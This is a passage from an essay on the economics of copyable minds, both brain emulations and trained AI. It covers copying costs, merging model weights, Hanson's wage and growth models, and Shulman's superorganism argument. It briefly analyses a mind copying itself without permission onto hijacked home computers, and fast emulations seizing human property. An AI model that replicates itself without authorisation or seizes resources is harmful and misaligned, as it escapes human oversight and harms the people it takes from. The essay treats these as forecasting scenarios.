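Let F be the cost of producing the first skilled mind, N the number of copies, and c the cost of running one copy for a given period. Then

average cost per copy = F/N + c.

Each human education trains only one person. A law school can teach hundreds of students in one lecture hall, but each student still has to spend years learning the law.

For an early emulation, F would be at least the roughly $100 billion cost of the scan, not counting the research needed to turn the scan into a working model. At $40,000 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year would cost $80 million.

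| Copies, each running for one working year | F/N | c | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $80 million | $100.08 billion |
| 100 | $1 billion | $80 million | $1.08 billion |
| 2,000 | $50 million | $80 million | $130 million |

The last row is roughly the number of emulations that all the world's AI chips could run at the end of 2026. At that number, copying has removed almost all of the scanning cost per worker, but more copies could never bring the average below $80 million. Research that reduces the running cost, c, would therefore matter more than a cheaper scan. The cost of that research would be part of F, since every copy would benefit.

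### How many copies the training hardware could run

Trained AI is in a better position, because the computers that train a model can also run it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimates how many copies this would allow. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do through a computer, and assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and running it takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing that went into training would then be enough for

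10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. The developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In the terms of the cost formula, this is the number of copies at which each one's share of the training equals the cost of running it for a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running a mind takes a tenth of the computation given by the central estimate in the report he drew on. With the central estimate, the computation used for training would provide about 30 million years of running time. He also counts only operations and ignores memory, which turned out to be the tighter limit for emulations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects the resources used for training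 to be enough to run millions of instances, and clusters to reach the necessary size by about 2027. But he also expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so one million could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

An emulation would not come with a stock of hardware like this. Much of its initial cost would go on microscopes and technicians, so its owner would have to obtain chips separately to run it.

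### Increasing returns to scale

Training and running can also reinforce each other. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) work out how in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. T is the computing used for training, I is the computing used for running copies, and f(T, I) is the output. They make two assumptions. The first is that doubling I doubles output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that developers who divide T by x can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^k. Their earlier work suggests that k is about 1, with substantial uncertainty.

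Setting x equal to T gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^k) = constant × I × T^k.

If a company doubles both kinds of computing, its output grows by a factor of 2 × 2^k. With k = 1, output quadruples. It doubles once because there are twice as many workers, and again because each worker is twice as productive for the same running cost. Even with k = 0.5, output would grow 2.8-fold. A company that doubles its staff by hiring people of the same ability would normally expect at most to double its output, unless it also found better ways of working.

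Erdil and Besiroglu recognise that the trade-off has limits. It usually holds over a few orders of magnitude, and every piece of output needs some minimum amount of computing, however well trained the model is. They also don't account for the fact that prices usually fall when a company sells much more of something.

Copying would work the same way for emulations, but they might not offer the gain that comes from extra training. A more accurate scan makes an emulation more like the original, as Chalmers pointed out, but it does not make the emulation more skilled at a job such as law. Extra spending would increase the output of each chip only if it paid for something else, such as software that runs the same brain on less hardware.

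### The advantage already exists in trained AI

AI companies already rely on copying trained models. Erdil and Besiroglu note that developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. At 50 chips per instance, a training cluster of 50,000 chips could run 1,000 instances, each of which can answer many users at once. Every instance starts with everything the model learned in training.

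The running costs are still large. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. The total does not separate training from running. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman illustrates the general point with Microsoft Windows. Anyone can copy the software as often as the licence allows, but every extra computer costs money.

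Hardware would also limit a mind that tried to copy itself without permission. Sotala estimates that a mind that hijacked home computers, as criminals do, could make 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes that each copy needs only 10^13 FLOP/s and that the mind hijacks 350,000 machines, each a hundred times as fast as a typical one in 2012. Those machines would together provide about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A compact AI might spread this way, but the five-compartment emulation would need more than four times that much computing power to run a single copy at normal speed, even with event-driven software.

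Copying a mind also doesn't fill gaps in its abilities. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. More copies can help if failures are partly due to chance and someone can recognise a good answer. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. More copies don't help when they all lack the same knowledge needed for the task.

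### Copies share their mistakes

Shared gaps become dangerous when copies check one another's work. Suppose a contract contains a damaging clause, and each of three lawyers has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one contract out of 1,000. But if the lawyers are copies, and in 8% of contracts the clause involves a point of law the original never understood, all three will miss it in at least 80 out of 1,000. Human lawyers who studied from the same textbooks don't make fully independent mistakes either, but they have far less in common than copies do.

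The same similarity makes the copies easier to deceive. A fraudster whose story convinces one copy has a good chance of convincing the rest with it. But an employer who tests one new copy thoroughly also learns a lot about the others, which wouldn't happen with new graduates.

An employer could reduce the risk by copying several different people. If each original costs F to produce, using ten makes the average cost 10F/N + c. The extra cost per copy may be small when N is in the millions. With only 2,000 emulations at the prices above, using ten originals instead of one would add $450 million to the cost of each emulation.

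### Old habits and missing local knowledge

Exact copying passes on bad habits along with skills. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, and many found odd solutions such as sliding along on its back. The team then increased gravity by half. Networks that started with an exact copy of the trained weights adapted much more slowly than those whose weights had passed through the artificial bottleneck, because the exact copies first had to unlearn the odd solutions. The bottleneck had removed these and kept the ordinary way of running. But it did not always help, as a compressed network that had learned to read digits was somewhat slower than an untrained one at learning to recognise clothes.

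In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that minds lose flexibility as they accumulate experience, much as large programs become harder to change after years of modification, and he expects this to happen to emulations too. If he is right, even perfect hardware would not keep an emulation productive forever. Human evidence can't easily settle the matter, because people's brains age biologically while they gain experience. Emulations might let researchers separate the two effects for the first time.

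Employers could respond by saving a mind in its prime and making every new copy from that state. But a lawyer saved in 2040 and copied in 2045 would not know about laws passed in between. Trained AI has the same problem because its weights contain no information about events after its training data ended, although it can look up newer information. If each copy of the lawyer studied the new laws separately, the employer would pay for the same lessons once per copy. It would be cheaper to bring one copy up to date and then duplicate it, but the lawyer would then be five years older in experience and perhaps a little less flexible.

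Some of what a copy learns is useless to most other copies. Zador gives the example of an animal that inherits a tendency to look for fruit in trees but has to learn where the local groves are. Similarly, copies of one lawyer at a hundred firms would each have to get to know different clients and colleagues. If this costs L for each copy, the average cost becomes F/N + L + c, and making more copies does not reduce L. The other copies don't gain what one copy learns at its own firm unless someone can merge them.

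## Combining what separate copies learn

If a hundred copies of one lawyer each spend a year at a different firm, copying one of them again would pass on only that copy's year of experience. Merging them would put all hundred years of experience into one mind, which the owner could then copy.

Hinton argues that digital networks can already pool experience in this way. Thousands of identical networks each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, so each one learns from all the data. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

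### Averaging the changes

Suppose two copies start with the same three weights. Copy A then trains on contracts and copy B on court judgments.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Change in A | +0.10 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Change in B | +0.06 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Average change | +0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |
| New value in both copies | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.80 |

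Both kinds of text raised the first weight, and averaging keeps that increase. Only the judgments changed the second weight, so averaging halves the change. The third weight moved in opposite directions in the two copies, and averaging returns it to its starting value.

Halving a lesson does little harm if the copies average after every small step. Let θ stand for the shared weights, η for the step size, and L_A and L_B for the loss (a measure of error) on each copy's data. Training moves each copy's weights a short way in the direction that reduces its own loss. The average of the two results is

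θ − η × ½(∇L_A + ∇L_B),

where ∇ marks the direction in which a loss rises fastest. A single network training on both sets of data at once would take exactly the same step. If the network still makes mistakes on the judgments, they will push the second weight again at the next step.

Developers commonly train large models this way, but the chips must exchange data at every step, and one broken chip can hold up all the rest. A method called DiLoCo lets each copy take many steps alone before averaging their changes. The equality above then holds only approximately, because after the first step the copies calculate their changes from different weights.

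The approximation is good. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google trained eight copies of a network on different data (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). They divided the network into 24 pieces and averaged one piece across the copies at each step, so each piece was averaged every 24 steps. For models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, the result matched ordinary training. When the team simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, the separate copies spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training, and scored about as well on tests.

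The copies do need to keep synchronizing, however. When some ran faster than others and the program accepted updates from whichever reported first, the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tasks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tasks. Waiting briefly for more copies to report recovered nearly all of the lost performance. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) likewise warns that training can become unstable if copies miss the synchronization steps that remove the differences between them.

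### Why a shared starting point matters

Twenty-four steps is a short separation. At the other extreme, averaging networks that never shared a starting point usually fails, even if they do the same job perfectly.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, two small networks might each receive the numbers x and y. In the first, one hidden unit carries x, the other carries y, and the output is three times the first unit minus the second. The other network has its units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so both networks compute 3x − y. In the averaged network, each hidden unit carries (x + y)/2 and each output weight is 1, so the output is x + y.

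Song and Zheng (2026) explain how general this problem is in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders that all compute the same thing, which is about 3.6 million orders for ten units. Networks that start from different random weights settle on unrelated orders. Researchers can search for the reordering that makes two networks most alike, then average the networks, though they may also have to correct differences in how strongly the matched units respond. Networks that start from the same trained weights mostly avoid the problem, because each unit tends to keep its role.

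Even matched networks can drift too far apart. If d is the distance between two trained networks' weights and K is the greatest curvature of the loss, then

loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ K × d² / 8.

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the damage that averaging could do, although the actual damage may be much smaller.

Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, mixed language models of different sizes without matching their units. They padded the smaller model, mostly with zeros, until it was the same shape as the larger one. Near-equal mixtures often collapsed, but a mixture dominated by one model could work. One pair of models scored 70.4 and 74.2 on average, and their best mixture scored 75.3, about one point above the better model. That mixture was the best of four ratios, none of which gave the minor partner more than 4%, so the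 result hardly amounts to combining what the two models had learned.

### What survives a merger

Merging works much better for specialists with a common ancestor. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine fields, such as algebra, chemistry and programming, and tested 10,866 mergers of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. With k specialists in the merger, the average loss across the fields was roughly

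floor + A/k.

By this formula, merging five specialists closes 80% of the gap between a single specialist and the floor, and merging nine closes 89%. Larger models had lower floors. The merged models performed almost as well as one model trained on all nine fields, and took a tiny fraction of the computing.

The floor also reveals a limit of merging. In Wang and colleagues' theory, as k grows, the merged model approaches the common ancestor plus the average of the specialists' changes. More specialists make that average less noisy, but each one's change isn't added in full. A change that only one copy in a hundred made would shrink to a hundredth of its size.

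Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested how combining copies affects memory. They trained three copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on 3,000 news passages each. All three copies saw the same 1,000 passages, and the other 2,000 were different for each copy. The team then scored memory of the passages. A score of 1 means memory no better than the original GPT-2's, and lower scores mean stronger memory.

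| Model | Passages one copy saw | Passages all three saw |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy, tested on its own passages | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The average of the three copies | about 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on everything | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The merged model kept the shared memories almost intact but lost much of what only one copy had read. In another experiment, the team trained six copies of a model to classify film reviews, teaching each a different shortcut to the answer. The model made by averaging the six lost nearly all the shortcuts but classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did.

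These were small, old models, and the team used plain averaging. But in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) found the same pattern in networks that recognise images. They also found that averaging earlier and later states of one network preserved more knowledge than averaging two networks trained in parallel, though task-specific knowledge still faded quickly.

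Plain averaging of the hundred lawyers would probably preserve their knowledge of a new statute they had all studied, but lose most of what each had learned about its own clients. That loss is useful if the aim is to remove individual quirks or protect privacy, but an employer who merges copies usually wants to keep what each copy knows that the others don't.

### Merging copies of an emulation

Copies of one scan start with the same neurons in the same places, so a programmer could find the same synapse in each copy and subtract its original strength to see how experience had changed it. If one copy had grown a synapse that another lacked, the programmer could treat the missing one as having zero strength. A full comparison would also have to cover changes in receptors and in the neurons themselves.

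Comparing the changes is easier than combining them. In the fly model described earlier, a neuron fires when its input raises it 7 millivolts above rest. Suppose a smell originally raises a neuron by 4 millivolts, and a bad experience in copy A increases this to 8, while in copy B it stays at 4. The neuron now responds to the smell in A but not in B. Averaging the two gives 6 millivolts, which is too little to make the neuron fire, so the merged mind loses the response entirely even though it keeps half the change in strength.

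The programmer could add the changes instead of averaging them, which would give 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 millivolts and preserve the response. But if a hundred copies had all learned the same lesson, adding their changes would give 404 millivolts. A good rule would have to add the changes from lessons that only one copy learned and average the changes from shared lessons, even though a single synapse may take part in both. Merging frequently might help by keeping the copies similar, as it does for trained AI, but nobody has an emulation to test this on.

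Memories of different events need not conflict. A lawyer merged from two copies could remember being in two courtrooms on the same afternoon, which would be strange but not contradictory. Conflicting judgments are harder to combine. If one copy came to trust a witness and the other decided she was lying, averaging might leave the merged lawyer with no opinion, or with memories of both meetings but little sense of why they led to different conclusions.

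Combining what two different people have learned poses a more basic problem. Their brains differ in wiring and number of neurons, so there may be no one-to-one match between their neurons. Without a match, averaging their synapses would mix unrelated connections. Matching units works for artificial networks because engineers give them identical layouts. It might also work for two worms, whose neurons researchers can identify individually.

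### Joining minds and sharing skills

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suggest connecting minds instead of averaging them. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million fibres. When surgeons cut these, the patient seems to have two minds with separate knowledge and preferences, so Sotala and Valpola infer that adding enough connections between two people's brains could produce one mind. They propose three ways of doing it:

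- Wire two living brains together. This would probably take millions of connections, whereas an implant they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes.
- Give each person an "exocortex", an artificial extension that gradually learns to work with the brain, and then link the extensions.
- Emulate both brains on one computer and add connections in software.

This approach doesn't require matching neurons, because each brain would learn from experience what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola note that when surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part learned to represent sights. They expect an exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to become part of a mind.

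Two connected emulations would still need the hardware of two brains, while a network made by averaging the weights of two others needs no more hardware to run than one of them. If someone later cut the connections, each mind might lose access to what the other had stored. Sotala and Valpola would prefer several trains of thought to share one set of synapses, so that each could use what the others learned. That design again requires a rule for combining synaptic changes, which they don't specify.

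The minds might also have reasons to refuse to merge. Two people who both support communism could merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. A lawyer might be unwilling to reveal clients' secrets, and copies working for opposite sides of a lawsuit could not merge without betraying both clients.

Transferring a single skill would avoid some of these difficulties. Sotala imagines digital minds sharing self-contained skill modules, so that one mind could master a skill for all the others. Developers can already approximate this with AI models that share an ancestor, by subtracting the ancestor's weights from a specialist's and adding the difference to another model. Song and Zheng describe a method that transplants only the roughly 1% of weights that matter most for a task.

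No one knows whether skills in a brain are similarly compact. A lawyer's ability to negotiate, for example, may depend on memories of particular people and on a dislike of losing. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether knowledge can be transferred between minds without also transferring values and goals.

### How much each copy learns

The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objects that parallel copies help less if each learns far less from an experience than a human does. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn what a person learns from one. If 1,000 copies each see one example a day and pool what they learn perfectly, together they learn only as much as one person who sees one example a day.

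Developers can respond by running more copies. At the same rate, 100,000 copies would learn 100 lessons a day, and every copy would have all 100, whereas 100 people who had learned one lesson each would still need to teach one another. This works for routine contracts, which exist in huge numbers, but not for a kind of shipping dispute that reaches court twice a year, because extra copies don't create extra disputes. Developers could make a network study the two cases repeatedly or practise on invented variations, but the variations would only be as good as someone's understanding of the originals.

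Huszár's objection is weaker for emulations because, with the right plasticity rules, an emulation would learn as much from one case as the original person would. Emulations would therefore learn better from rare events than trained AI, which is better at pooling what its copies learn.

In current AI, most of this pooling happens before release. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, partly because training on new material can overwrite older abilities, which Hess and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. A chatbot can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation, and some systems save notes for later conversations, which makes them rather like a frozen emulation with a notebook. If one instance works out how to handle an unusual contract, the others learn nothing from it unless they can read its notes.

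Developers can also collect records of use, where users and the law allow it, and train the next version on them. This pools the data before training. The GPT-2 model trained on everything also learned from pooled data, and it memorized far more of the private passages than the merged model did.

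## Wages and growth when workers can be copied

Copying could change what skilled work pays even if nobody learns how to merge the copies afterwards. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that it would push wages down to roughly the cost of keeping an emulation running. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Emulations can do most of the jobs that people do.
2. Copying an emulation is cheap, and nobody prevents it.
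3. At least a few capable emulations will agree to copying even if the copies earn very little.
4. So whenever a copy would earn more than it costs to run, someone will pay to make one. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the wage a little.

If w is the wage for an hour of work and c is the cost of running a copy for that hour, the rule is

copy while w > c,

and copying stops once w has fallen to c.

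Hanson illustrates the third step with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about having more people like her around. She might accept an investor's offer to pay for a copy if she expects the copy to find life worth living on what it earns. If wages are well above the minimum needed for that, the copy could even start out in debt for its own hardware. Many uploads would refuse such terms, but the few who accepted could be copied enough times to fill every vacancy. Hanson expects copies of one upload to end up as a large fraction of all contract lawyers, and human lawyers would have to match the copies' price.

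### The break-even point

At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation that runs at human speed on n chips costs 2n dollars an hour. To compete with a human who earns $200 an hour, it can use at most 100 chips, but the earlier estimate was 20,000.

An emulation running at s times human speed does s hours of human work in each hour, so the condition becomes w > 2n/s, which is easier to meet as s increases.

| Chips | Speed | Cost per hour of work | Compared with a $200 wage |
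|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Human speed | $40,000 | 200 times as much |
| 20,000 | 5 times human speed | $8,000 | 40 times as much |
| 500 | 5 times human speed | $200 | Equal |
| 100 | Human speed | $200 | Equal |

Running an emulation faster at first makes each hour of its thought cheaper, because the chips needed for its memory stand partly idle at human speed. Once those chips are fully busy, doubling the speed takes twice the hardware, so an hour of thought gets no cheaper. If hardware prices halved every two years, the remaining 40-fold gap in cost would close in about 11 years.

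After break-even, wages in general would fall gradually, and only as factories made more hardware. The 40 million chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run 400,000 emulations at 100 chips each. That might be enough to overwhelm the market for contract lawyers, but not a world economy with billions of workers. Employers would bid against one another for the chips, so at first c would rise towards w and the chips' owners would take most of the gain.

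In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Under a standard formula, if land and capital stay fixed, output then grows roughly as L^(2/3), where L is the amount of labour, and the wage changes as L^(−1/3). Cutting the hourly wage from $200 to $20 would take 1,000 times as much labour, and output would grow 100-fold.

### From helping workers to replacing them

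Machines have mostly raised wages so far. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that machines took over nearly all farm work, which was once most people's job, yet real income per American worker is about 25 times what it was in the late 18th century.

Hanson explains that machines lower wages by replacing people at some tasks and raise them by making the remaining tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, cut the pay of stable hands but raised that of machinists and designers. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he compares human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. While the water covers only the shore, people move inland to work that has become more valuable. Because emulations would have nearly the same strengths as people, the land ahead of the water would be a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood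 most of it.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned this into a model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, including education, and L is labour. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U. While computers are expensive, U is zero, and human wages rise with output per person. Once a machine worker earns as much as the same spending on ordinary computers, investors start building machine workers, and from then on wages follow the price of computers down.

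Let a be the yearly growth of technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

before: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1%, h = 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year and the second gives 45%. Output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, because factories could make labour as well as tools, and that labour would get cheaper as fast as computers do.

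The wage in this model halves every two years. The number of machine workers grows at the rate the wage falls plus the rate output grows, about 80% a year, and so doubles roughly every ten months. Output per worker therefore falls even though total output grows rapidly.

Even a small lasting demand for human labour changes the outcome for people considerably. Some customers may always want a human waiter or musician. If such jobs keep human labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with the economy.

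In a more gradual version, machines take over one type of job after another. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in a job near the top of the range as in one near the bottom. With output per person growing 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three-quarters in four years. Workers in the middle of that range would have little time to retrain.

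### How fast output could double

Hanson later forecast much faster growth, based on two rougher arguments. One extrapolates from history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. He concludes that the next era's economy would double in a week to a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

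His other argument concerns machines that make machines. Some 3D printers can print half their own parts in about three days. If making the other half took just as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of emulations, or "ems", uses a doubling time of one month.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), called this its "single craziest claim". He expects zoning rules, scarce resources and crowded locations to slow growth. He also expects delays from any essential task that emulations do badly, since people would still have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that such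 obstacles delayed those eras but did not prevent them, and that a city or nation that removed them first might quickly dominate the rest.

Hanson's reply is a good answer to the claim that rapid growth is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect a doubling time of a month. Two past transitions are a tiny sample. The printer example leaves out the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply the printer. Even the 18-month figure assumes that investors can produce every kind of capital instantly, and it depends heavily on assumptions about how technology improves. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, moving jobs worth about 1% of output from people to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

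Some models put a ceiling on output instead. One by Konrad Kording and a co-author, discussed on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In it, output and wages level off however much AI there is. For example, if design accounts for half the cost of a house and construction for the other half, making design free would only halve the price. Emulations that controlled robots could do much of the construction too, so the ceiling would depend on how quickly factories could build robots and obtain materials.

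Faster growth would not necessarily improve each worker's life. When a reader asked what the emulations would produce, Hanson answered that it would mostly be what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling.

### A society of copies

Many of the predictions in *The Age of Em* follow from cheap copying. A copy of an outstanding worker costs no more to run than a copy of an average one, so employers would almost always choose the outstanding one. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, and he calls all the copies of one person a clan. In 1994 he acknowledged that large families of copies might do worse in creative trades, where varied thinking is valuable.

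Skilled workers would also stop earning much more than unskilled ones. Firms today hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers cost more than janitors. If emulated lawyers and janitors cost the same to run, firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, according to a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have been scanned, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

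Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An emulation would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire when it finished its task, often after an hour of its own time. An ordinary emulation that worked 12 hours in every 24 would have to earn twice its hourly running cost while working to cover its rest, an expense that a spur would not have. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned on the job would usually be lost.

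Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Managers would run fast to coordinate more people, while retired emulations could run at a thousandth of human speed for a thousandth of the price. He expects a typical worker to run at 1,000 times human speed, and so to experience a thousand years in each calendar year. The emulation described earlier could run at only about five times human speed on today's chips, so his forecast depends on specialised hardware that does not exist yet.

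Karnofsky draws heavily on the book in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* but finds much of it too specific. That criticism seems fair, because although the predictions about spurs and clans assume little more than cheap copying and competition, those about marriage, religion and working hours also depend on which people investors choose to scan.

### Limits on copying

Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or a strong international agreement, some country would allow copying even if others forbade it, and that people might copy themselves in secret under a global ban. The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum predicts a large black market unless enforcement is worldwide and severe.

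Hardware requirements make this argument weaker for the first emulations than for later ones. A computer with 20,000 chips can draw up to 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide, and its owner must buy the chips from a few large manufacturers. An emulation that fitted on 100 chips would draw about 70 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary office building. Restrictions might therefore work for years and then become much harder to enforce.

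Hanson preferred taxes to bans. He also argued that delay would make the eventual change more unequal, because hardware would keep getting cheaper. The first few uploads could then copy themselves in huge numbers before anyone else could compete.

Emulations might themselves limit how many copies are made. The book assumes that enough of them will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they will not organise to avoid competing. Hanson's forecast of a handful of clans makes the second assumption less secure, because a few clans could agree on a price more easily than a million strangers could. They would have a reason to do so, since a wage equal to running cost leaves nothing to repay the scan or the training. In 1994 Hanson expected some families to control their numbers and charge more than running cost to cover these expenses. But a high price would attract investors to scan someone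 new, so the clans could not keep wages far above what it would cost a newcomer to enter.

According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan thinks emulations would begin as slaves, because most people would not regard them as human. Slavery would matter enormously to the emulations but would hardly change the wage result. An owner would still make copies as long as their work was worth more than it cost, and would keep the difference. Hanson adds that owning slaves would bring little profit once competition had removed most of that difference. He also doubts Caplan's suggestion that owners would use threats of pain, since they seem useful only for the most routine and physical work.

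### Income from land and capital

Low wages need not make people poor if they have other income. In the example above, output grew 100-fold while the wage fell to a tenth. A third of income still goes to the owners of land and capital, so their income would grow 100-fold too.

| Share of income from land and capital before the change | Income afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | One-tenth of its former level |
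| 1% | 1.1 times its former level |
| One-third | 33 times its former level |

Someone who gets even 1% of their income from property would end up slightly richer, while someone who gets none would be ruined. The figures depend on the formula, but they show why Hanson and Caplan agree that people as a group could live well while wages fall to subsistence. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson advises making sure everyone has assets or insurance beforehand. In 1994 he suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Governments could also tax uploads and compensate the losers, though he conceded that political systems often fail to make such deals.

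All of this requires the emulations to respect human property. Caplan calculates that if each generation of fast emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but high speed could turn a small risk per generation into a large one per year. Hanson replied that he was offering "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

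### Competition from trained AI

*The Age of Em* assumed that when emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely. If a trained AI can do the same job for less, the wage falls to the AI's running cost, and copying the emulation is never profitable.

At $2 per chip-hour, an AI instance on 50 chips costs $100 an hour, half the $200 wage. Trained AI's hardware cost is therefore already below the wage, a threshold that emulations miss by a factor of 40. Trained AI is limited instead by the range of jobs it can do reliably. Early emulations would have to compete for the jobs it still does badly, and that market shrinks as AI improves.

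Hanson has kept his general forecast. According to a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicts that the economy will begin to double every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries. The Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* page lists a 2026 talk on *The Age of Em*.

The wage argument applies to any worker that people can copy. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) applies it to AI that can replace people at every task. Barnett expects that new technology may keep wages high for years, but progress must eventually slow, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy would limit production, and additional AI workers would push wages down. He puts the chance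 that wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Barnett accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to machines. This guarantees that they can trade but, as Barnett points out, not that they can live on what they earn. If a copy costing $2 an hour can do what a person does in an hour, employers who can have as many copies as they want will not pay the person much more than $2 an hour.

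Hanson's argument needs fewer premises for trained AI than for emulations. Developers don't ask an AI model to consent to low pay, and no one has to fund its rest or retirement. But its abilities are less like a person's than an emulation's would be. Hanson told MIT IDE that machines very different from humans are more likely to leave people many jobs, whereas an emulation that was much better than people at one job would probably be better at most. Trained AI may therefore replace human workers unevenly, raising pay for some human work for years after it has destroyed the market for the rest.

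## Selection, cooperation and power among copied minds

When wages fall to the cost of running a copy, emulations that do the same work a little more cheaply can outbid the rest for hardware. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked which emulations those would be. He concluded that they would form superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. His argument has five steps:

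1. People differ in how hard they work, how readily they would copy themselves and how much they would mind deletion.
2. An employer can get more work out of a computer if the emulations on it accept deletion.
3. In a competitive market, the lineages that get the most from their hardware can afford more of it. They multiply, and the others can no longer pay to run.
4. Copies that share goals can also cooperate where no court could enforce a contract, for example in a war.
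5. Unless some authority with worldwide power prevents it, most emulations will therefore end up in superorganisms.

Suppose a superorganism starts with one in every 1,000 emulations and gets twice as much work from each chip as its rivals do. If the ratio of its members to theirs doubles each time chips come up for rent, it will make up half the population after ten rounds, or ten months if leases last a month. With an advantage of only 5%, it would need 142 rounds, or about twelve years.

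A country could ban such groups, but one that allowed them might grow much faster and overtake it. Shulman also imagines two states that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, while the members of a superorganism would regard the loss as no worse than routine deletion, because new copies could soon replace the old ones. Recovering from a 90% loss would take 3.3 doublings, or about five years at the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's early growth model.

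The argument also applies to minds that do not come from brains. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied it to any software that can replace human workers.

### Snapshots, experiments and loyalty tests

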